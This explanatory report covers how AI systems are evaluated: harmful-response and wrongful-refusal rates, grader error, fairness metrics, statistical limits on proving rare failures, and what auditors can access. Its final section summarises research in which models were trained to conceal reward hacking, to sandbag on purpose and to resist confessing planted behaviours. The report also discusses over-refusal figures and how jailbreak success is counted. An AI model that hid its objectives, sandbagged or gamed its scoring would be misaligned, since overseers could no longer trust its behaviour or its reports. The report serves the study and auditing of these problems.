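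They kept the severity of failures out of their overall score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, because the final result alone may look fine. For example, the usual metric counts booking the right flight as a success even if the agent first deleted half the customer's calendar.

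### Safety: harmful responses, attacks and wrongful refusals

Chatbot safety tests mainly use three rates. The harmful-response rate is the share of dangerous requests that get a harmful reply. The attack success rate is the same share when a tester tries to defeat the system's safeguards, for example by rewording or disguising the request. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system declines.

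A low harmful-response rate means little unless the wrongful-refusal rate is also known. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both rates in 21 models that anyone can download. The table gives rounded results for four of them on OR-Bench, a benchmark with many harmless prompts that look risky.

| Model | Harmful responses | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
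| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Airavata refused far more harmless requests than the others and still gave harmful replies to more than a tenth of the dangerous ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, practically zero. *SSP-Bench* instead found a strong correlation, 0.84, between a model's safety score and its rate of wrongful refusals. The studies used different models and prompts, so neither figure can be generalized, and a buyer has to ask for both rates.

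Vendors and researchers often instead report the overall refusal rate, which mixes correct refusals with wrongful ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts of varying risk and found that this rate ranked the models in the wrong order. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but was better at telling dangerous prompts from legitimate ones. Kimi K2.6 refused most often and barely distinguished between the two kinds of prompt.

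A harmful-response rate can mislead if the prompts used to measure it don't ask for anything harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. One was "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?", which a chatbot could answer without breaking any reasonable reading of its maker's rules. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly called for a violation of OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier study had reported success rates of over 80% for attacks in this category and treated those successes as a failure of the safeguards.

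The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a dangerous request succeeds on 1% of tries. A tester who tries once will usually see the attack fail, but one who tries 392 times has a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because another study had given one attack method that many tries per request and a rival method only one. The study reported success rates of 89% and 31%, respectively, and concluded that the first method was better. Either way of counting can be valid, but the two results can't be compared, because a single try suits a claim about ordinary users and many tries suit a claim about a determined attacker.

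A grader, more often a program than a person, decides whether each reply was harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under the same attack. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the grader and the model. A researcher who labelled every reply by hand got 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, a difference well within chance.

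Two of the graders gave opposite results on which model was safer. One gave Llama-2 the higher rate, 4.4% against 1.9%, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The other, OpenAI's moderation tool, gave Llama-3 the higher rate, 7.7% against 3.5%. It flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the human labeller did not count, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool assessed only the reply, so it could flag a refusal for mentioning bombs.

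Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. The harm rate also depended on the cutoff. With one grader, which scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as harmful and 1.3% when only 5s did. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on this kind of testing. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. One person did Wan and colleagues' hand labeling, so the labels are a reference point and not ground truth.

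Grader error follows a simple formula. If a grader catches a share T of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share F of the harmless ones, then on average:

measured rate = T × true rate + F × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally unsafe systems can appear to differ. Both systems give harmful replies half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each system's replies correctly. But the first system's measured rate is 46% if its T is 76% and its F is 16%, while the second's is 60% if its T is 90% and its F is 30%. This could happen if one system refused in an unusual style that confused the grader.

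The relative error is larger when a system is safe. If the true rate is 1%, T is 90% and F is 5%, the measured rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate, and most of the replies labelled harmful are harmless. A vendor that knows T and F from a hand-labelled sample can solve the formula for the true rate, so a buyer should ask for that sample along with the measured rate.

### One application, three kinds of test

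Scores also depend on the people who use the system during the test. NIST's ARIA pilot put the same applications through three kinds of test. According to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a user's diet, and planning trips.

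NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three kinds of test. Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm that an application does what its maker claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application's safeguards fail. In field testing, people use it as they might in ordinary life. Annotators then assessed the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10 for validity and reliability, where a higher score means more risk.

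One travel planner scored 0.72 in model testing, 2.88 in red teaming and 2.36 in field testing. A buyer who saw only the first score would have thought it nearly free of risk. One meal planner scored highest in model testing, with 6.30, compared with 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Its eight fixed prompts included a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few field testers are likely to have made. Scripted prompts can therefore make an application look better or worse than it is in use, and a model may also behave differently if it detects a test. NIST warns against comparing the two planners' scores with each other because their tasks differed.

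Users and annotators did not always agree either. In field tests of one television application, the users' answers gave a risk score of 5.00, while the annotators' labels gave 3.58. For the travel planner, the users' risk score was lower than the annotators', at 1.67 against 3.06. An application could violate its guardrails by releasing forbidden information or by withholding permitted information, so the pilot counted harmful responses and wrongful refusals together. In one set of judgements, the annotators found a violation 185 times, found none 445 times and could not tell 111 times.

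The pilot's scenarios were stand-ins for more serious ones. Plot spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information. This makes testing cheap and harmless, but a chatbot that withholds spoilers may still reveal a customer's address, so evaluators need separate evidence that results from the stand-ins apply to the serious cases. ARIA is better seen as a method for finding disagreements between tests than as a source of safety ratings. NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this type in September 2026.

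### Fairness: selection rates and error rates

An average can hide differences between groups of people. In Al Hasan and Biswas's study, Airavata gave harmful replies to 9% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any model. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A closely related model refused to engage with a user who wrote only about being proud to be Jewish.

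For tools that make decisions about people, the simplest fairness metric is the selection rate, the share of a group's members that the tool selects. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted hiring guidelines that treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a general sign of adverse impact. The invented hiring tool from earlier has a ratio of exactly 0.8, so it just passes this four-fifths rule.

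The four-fifths rule can prompt an investigation, but it is a poor definition of fairness. A tool that selects 1% of women and 2% of men fails with a ratio of 0.5, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. A tool that selects 72% of women and 90% of men passes, although the rates differ by 18 points. With few applicants, one extra hire can move the ratio across the threshold. The impact ratio's great practical advantage is that an employer can calculate it from a list of applicants and hiring decisions, without any ground truth.

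Other fairness metrics do need ground truth, because they compare a tool's errors across groups. Equal error rates means that every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Equal predictive value means that the same share of the people flagged in each group turn out to have the outcome the tool predicted.

These two metrics conflicted in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of high-risk Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*,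 analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and found that both were right. Chouldechova also proved that no adjustment of COMPAS could have satisfied both sides.

The proof needs only four quantities, all measured within one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that will reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who will reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of future reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
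- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who won't reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.

In a group of N people, pN will reoffend, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. These are its true positives. PPV is true positives divided by all flags, so for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. The number of false positives is therefore (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who won't reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

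FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates. The last two factors are then equal and the first is not, so the false positive rates have to differ. The only escapes are extreme cases, such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the numbers for two invented groups are:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
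|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

A person in Group 1 who will never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in Group 2. If the vendor improved the tool for Group 1 until it wrongly flagged only 25 people, or 5%, the error rates would match. But PPV in Group 1 would rise to 94% (400 of 425), so a flagged person's chance of reoffending would differ between the groups. The selection rates would still differ too, at about 43% and 20%. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and that difference made unequal error rates unavoidable.

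Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions: the probabilities are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't have it. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to all three only if one of those cases nearly holds. Replacing the tool with a person wouldn't remove the conflict, because the theorem applies to human judgments too.

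Both results take the measured base rates as given, but those rates may be wrong. Researchers usually count a new arrest as reoffending. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ even when the groups behave identically. A tool can then have equal predictive value across groups for arrests but not for crimes.

### Choosing a fairness metric by context

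Since no metric can satisfy everyone, the choice has to depend on what the tool's output does to people. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Equal selection rates may suit hiring or university admissions, where law or policy may call for selecting similar proportions of each group, but Chouldechova finds them hard to justify for predicting crime. Kleinberg and colleagues consider calibration crucial for a risk tool and add that it may still be important to know whether the other fairness conditions fail. They deliberately don't recommend a way to resolve the conflict between these conditions.

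The best argument for looking at error rates is that they can translate directly into harm. In a simple policy that Chouldechova analyses, every defendant rated high-risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. If the two penalties differ by 12 months, and the false positive rate is 20% in Group 1 and 5% in Group 2, then people in Group 1 who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.8 months more (15% of 12 months) than their counterparts in Group 2. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help with staying out of trouble. A false positive there may give someone support they didn't need, and the more serious error is to miss a person who did need it.

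The same reasoning applies to the invented examples. A missed case of sepsis can kill, so a hospital should first compare the alert's false negative rates across groups of patients. It should also compare predictive values, because nurses may learn to ignore alerts for a group in which most are false. An employer can start with impact ratios, but these can't show whether the hiring tool recognises good candidates equally well in each group. To find out, the employer would have to hire some of the people the tool ranked low and see how well they do the job.

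## How much testing does a claim need?

Suppose a vendor and a buyer agree to measure a chatbot's failure rate as the share of dangerous test requests for which it gives useful help. The vendor sends 1,000 requests and the chatbot gives useful help on 20, so the measured failure rate is 2%. Another 1,000 requests of the same kind might produce 15 failures or 27. The measured rate is therefore an estimate of the true rate, which is the share the vendor would find with unlimited testing.

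A confidence interval is a range of true rates compatible with the result. For a rate p measured on n tests, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 0.44 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 1.1% to 2.9%. If many testers repeated the tests, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width takes four times as many tests.

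Comparing two systems takes more data than most people expect. If one model answers 90% of questions correctly and another 92%, a tester needs about 3,200 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results on each one usually reduces the number needed.

### When every test is clean

The standard error formula doesn't work when testing finds no failures. It gives an error of zero, which would mean that ten clean tests prove a system never fails. The tester can instead calculate the highest true failure rate at which a clean result would still be plausible.

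If the true failure rate is p, one test is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out every rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

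| Clean tests | The true failure rate could be as high as | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A claim that a system fails fewer than once in 10,000 uses needs about 30,000 tests without a failure at 95% confidence, or about 46,000 at 99%. If one test fails, the tester needs about 47,000 tests in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim at 95% confidence.

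These figures are upper limits, and the true failure rate may be far lower. A vendor needs it to be lower to have a good chance of passing. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance.

A "clean" test also means only that the grader found nothing wrong. If the grader catches a share T of the real failures, the bound rises to about 3/(nT), so 300 clean tests with a grader that misses half the failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. If a grader also wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, someone would have to read about 300 false alarms in 30,000 tests.

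### What the calculation assumes

The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, the tests are independent, and the system stays the same. Each of these assumptions is often false.

Tests resemble real use if the tester draws them at random from the requests that users will send. Passing three hundred tests in English is little evidence that a system will handle requests in Spanish. Attackers are harder to test for, because they search for failures and reuse what works. Suppose a certain wording defeats a chatbot's safeguards but appears in only one in a million ordinary requests. A random sample of 30,000 requests would miss it 97% of the time, yet an attacker who found it could use it every day. To judge a claim about attackers, a buyer therefore needs to know how skilled the testers were and how long they tried.

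Questions that come in clusters may not be independent. Suppose a reading test has 300 questions, ten on each of 30 passages. A system that misunderstands a passage may get all ten questions about it wrong. In the extreme case, where the ten answers are always all right or all wrong, the tester has only 30 independent cases, and a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate as high as 9.5% instead of 1%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to calculate "clustered" standard errors that account for this. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for these calculations, Miller's clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the ones evaluators usually report. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent questions.

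Repeated runs can mislead. Thirty prompts sent ten times each make 300 runs, but they cover only 30 prompts. The repeats measure how much the replies to one prompt vary. This matters because, as *evalci* notes, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. But the repeats can't show how the system handles prompts outside the test.

NIST published guidance on these problems in February 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency found that common practice often relies on unstated assumptions, confuses different measures of performance or fails to quantify uncertainty. The guidance, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of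 questions it represents. It recommends fitting a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. With those estimates, a tester can decide whether to write more questions or run the existing ones more often.

The third assumption fails whenever a vendor repairs its product. Suppose a vendor runs 300 tests, finds one failure, fixes it, and then passes all 300. The second result can't support the 1% bound, because the vendor changed the system to pass those particular tests. To support the bound, the vendor needs 300 new tests. Updating the underlying model also requires new tests. Even if the system never changes, users' questions can change enough to make the old tests unrepresentative.

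### Small groups

Fairness claims need more data than claims about a whole population, because the tester has to divide the sample into groups. Suppose a hiring tool selects 12 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. The selection rates are 24% and 20%, so the impact ratio, the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.83 and the tool passes the four-fifths rule. If it had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.75 and the tool would fail.

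The 95% confidence interval for the first ratio runs from about 0.40 to 1.75, so the data are compatible with a tool that selects women at less than half the rate of men and with one that strongly favours women. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to between 0.77 and 0.90. That is enough to show that the tool selects women less often than men, but not whether the ratio is above or below 0.8. The employer would need roughly 16,500 applicants of each sex to show that.

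Few employers have that many applicants for one kind of job. Those with fewer can pool several years of data, or a vendor can pool data from several customers. But the pooled ratio is an average, and it may hide a customer whose ratio is much worse.

Hospitals face the same problem with error rates. If 20 patients from a minority group develop sepsis and the alert catches 16 of them, its measured detection rate for the group is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. Checking more groups also raises the chance of a false positive. An auditor who compares 20 groups with the average, using a 95% test each time, has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if none exists.

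### Failures too rare to test for

Some claims are far stricter than one failure in 10,000. A requirement often quoted for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They doubted that anyone could show before deployment that complex software met the requirement.

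Their central argument applies Bayes' rule to an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If the software runs for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand hours without a failure give an even chance of another thousand. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the software must first run for a billion hours without one, which is about 114,000 years.

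An observer could start out more confident, but would need a basis for that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. A developer's good record provides only limited support. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short.

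Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper after 20 years and found its basic message still valid. They argued that the strictest claim anyone can support depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. It is not fixed at about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000, as many readers of the earlier paper thought. Faster computers had already moved the limit by making huge simulated tests possible. Once testing is inexpensive, they argued, the main doubt is whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct. The same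 doubt applies to automated graders of chatbot replies.

### Self-driving cars: from test miles to real use

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied similar statistics to self-driving cars. They treated each mile as a test and asked how many miles a fleet would need to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. For human drivers in the US, the 2013 rates were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

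| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

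The first row repeats the zero-failure calculation, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. The second row's figure for deaths comes from needing to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate that precisely. The mileage in the third row gives the fleet an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. At the time, Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

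Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. They suggested simulations and other methods, along with pilot schemes and regulations that would change as evidence came in. The benchmark for human drivers also changes over time. The US death rate had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

Ten years later, real use has supplied much of the missing evidence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo takes the human crashes from police records and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes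 to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Three is a small count, but it is compatible with a long-run average of at most about nine, still far below 58. The improvement is smaller for some kinds of crash. Rear-end injury crashes, for example, were 48% less common.

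Insurance claims are a second measure that doesn't depend on police records. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared only with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Waymo has an interest in these results, so the most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Researchers read crash descriptions and kept the crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Carrier Management (2026) gives the totals as 64 driverless Waymo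 crashes in about 50 million miles, and about 222 billion miles of human driving.

The institute's results varied a lot by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure is for injury crashes, while the institute's city figures also include crashes that only damaged property. Across all four cities, the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%.

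Critics have pointed out several limits of this evidence. The institute's study included no freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The cars often drive empty, so fewer people are inside to get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even when nobody is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to compare its cars with sober, attentive ones.

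Waymo pools the miles driven by many software versions because each version has too few on its own, so the results describe the average of past versions, not the next update. Waymo also says it has too few miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes. Its total is still just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required of a fleet with no deaths.

The data are therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets of these cities. But the company could get this evidence only by driving its cars among the public.

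### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Learning from use is less acceptable when one failure could be catastrophic, such as a chatbot giving someone working instructions for a chemical weapon. A widely used model answers billions of queries a day, but a typical test has only hundreds or thousands. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow that gap by getting more information from each test query.

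An ordinary test records whether one reply was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability that a query draws a harmful reply, either by sampling many replies or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. A query that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply. If each of 100,000 queries has even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

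The researchers based the forecast on the riskiest queries. They converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and found that the highest scores rise by nearly the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a harmful reply and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The forecast would then be about 5% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

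Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mostly with requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts of the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. In a smaller, more realistic experiment that sampled whole replies, they predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct.

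A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety claim, and the forecasts have no confidence level. A vendor therefore can't substitute a forecast for the 30,000 clean tests in the earlier example, although it could use one to decide which risks to fix before release. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which is only a rough stand-in for useful help. Each line depends on ten queries, so a different sample can change the forecast considerably.

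The deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, so nobody has checked the forecasts against billions of real queries. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. Real attackers change their requests when they see what the model refuses, and the paper does not establish how accurate the forecasts would be in that case.

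## What must an auditor be able to see?

An auditor can run 30,000 tests only if the vendor lets it send 30,000 requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that usage limits on commercial products may keep outsiders from getting statistically significant results. Even unlimited requests would not show what went into the training data or who approved the release. Two audits of the same system can therefore reach different conclusions only because the vendor showed one auditor more than the other.

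### Six kinds of access

Anyone can read a vendor's public documents, such as its safety policy and its system cards (the reports that accompany new models). Like the written policies that vendors attach to questionnaires, these documents can be evidence that a vendor promised to test its models, but not that it tested them properly. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the vendor softened or withheld bad results.

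An auditor with black-box access can test a system's behaviour directly. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a random sample of requests can be used to estimate how often a chatbot gives harmful replies, but can't show that it never does. The auditor also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The vendor can switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse requests, so that the auditor can find out what the system could do if its safeguards failed.

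*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and argues that results obtained this way reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the same version and settings that customers use and the system doesn't behave differently during a test.

Some auditors see more of each output, which is often called grey-box access. They can use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words to forecast rare failures, as Jones and colleagues did. They may also see the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. This text can support the claim that a model failed a hacking test because it refused rather than because it lacked the skill, but it can't establish that the written reasons are the real ones. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations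 of their decisions tend not to match how the models made those decisions.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's internal parameters and computations. The auditor can use them to calculate which changes to a request make a harmful reply more likely, whereas a black-box tester has to search by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. A small number of examples can undo most of a model's safety training, so fine-tuning can provide evidence that a model that refuses to discuss a weapon still contains the information needed to build one.

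Casper and colleagues give another example, a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. A black-box tester can only look for pandering in conversations, while a white-box auditor can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. If no classifier can tell the two groups apart from that activity, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way. White-box access still can't show whether the vendor obtained its training data lawfully.

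To check whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data, where the model could have memorised the answers, an auditor needs the training data and the records of how the vendor built and tested the system. These can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used datasets. But even flawless training data can't support a claim about the finished system's error rate.

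Staff interviews and governance records, such as board minutes and decision logs, can support the claim that a company followed its own release procedure. They can also show when staff were afraid to object. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys of Boeing employees who certified aircraft parts on behalf of the US aviation regulator, in which 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Testing the aircraft would not have revealed this. Interviews can't establish that a system is safe, though, because staff may sincerely trust a test that measures the wrong thing.

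Any kind of access is less useful if the auditor has too little time to use it. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Can auditors find a planted objective?

One way to test auditors is to plant a fault and see whether they find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

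This shows that people can find a concealed objective, but it gives only a vague idea of how often. Three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true success rate, and all four attempts concerned the same model. With so few teams, nobody can separate the effect of a team's access from its skill or luck. The same teams can't repeat the exercise, because they now know the answer. The game also included no models without a concealed objective, so it couldn't measure how often auditors would report one that wasn't there.

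In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one group of researchers prepared five models for a second group to audit. Two were "sandbaggers", which performed below their ability on some tests. The other three were innocent, but two of them had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. The second group had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and confidently judged one of the sandbaggers to be the only model fit for release.

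The investigators then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They had earlier missed one sandbagger, but training it on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply and revealed that it had been sandbagging. They also correctly cleared one model. But they dropped their correct suspicion of the other sandbagger because they ran out of time to train it on the one task where it underperformed. They ended with two correct verdicts out of five, slightly worse than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

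Being allowed to train the models helped the investigators, but it also gave them false leads, because training raised some innocent models' scores too. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of investigators and ten models, five of them from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the test repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

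| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus white-box "steering" of the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

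The three most successful tools were all black-box. On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. Steering towards honesty hurt the agent's performance most, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

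The agent also missed good evidence. One white-box tool showed that a model's internal activity was related to the format of programming problems, a strong clue to its planted habit of faking solutions to pass tests. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never found the habit. A better auditor might have learned more from the same access.

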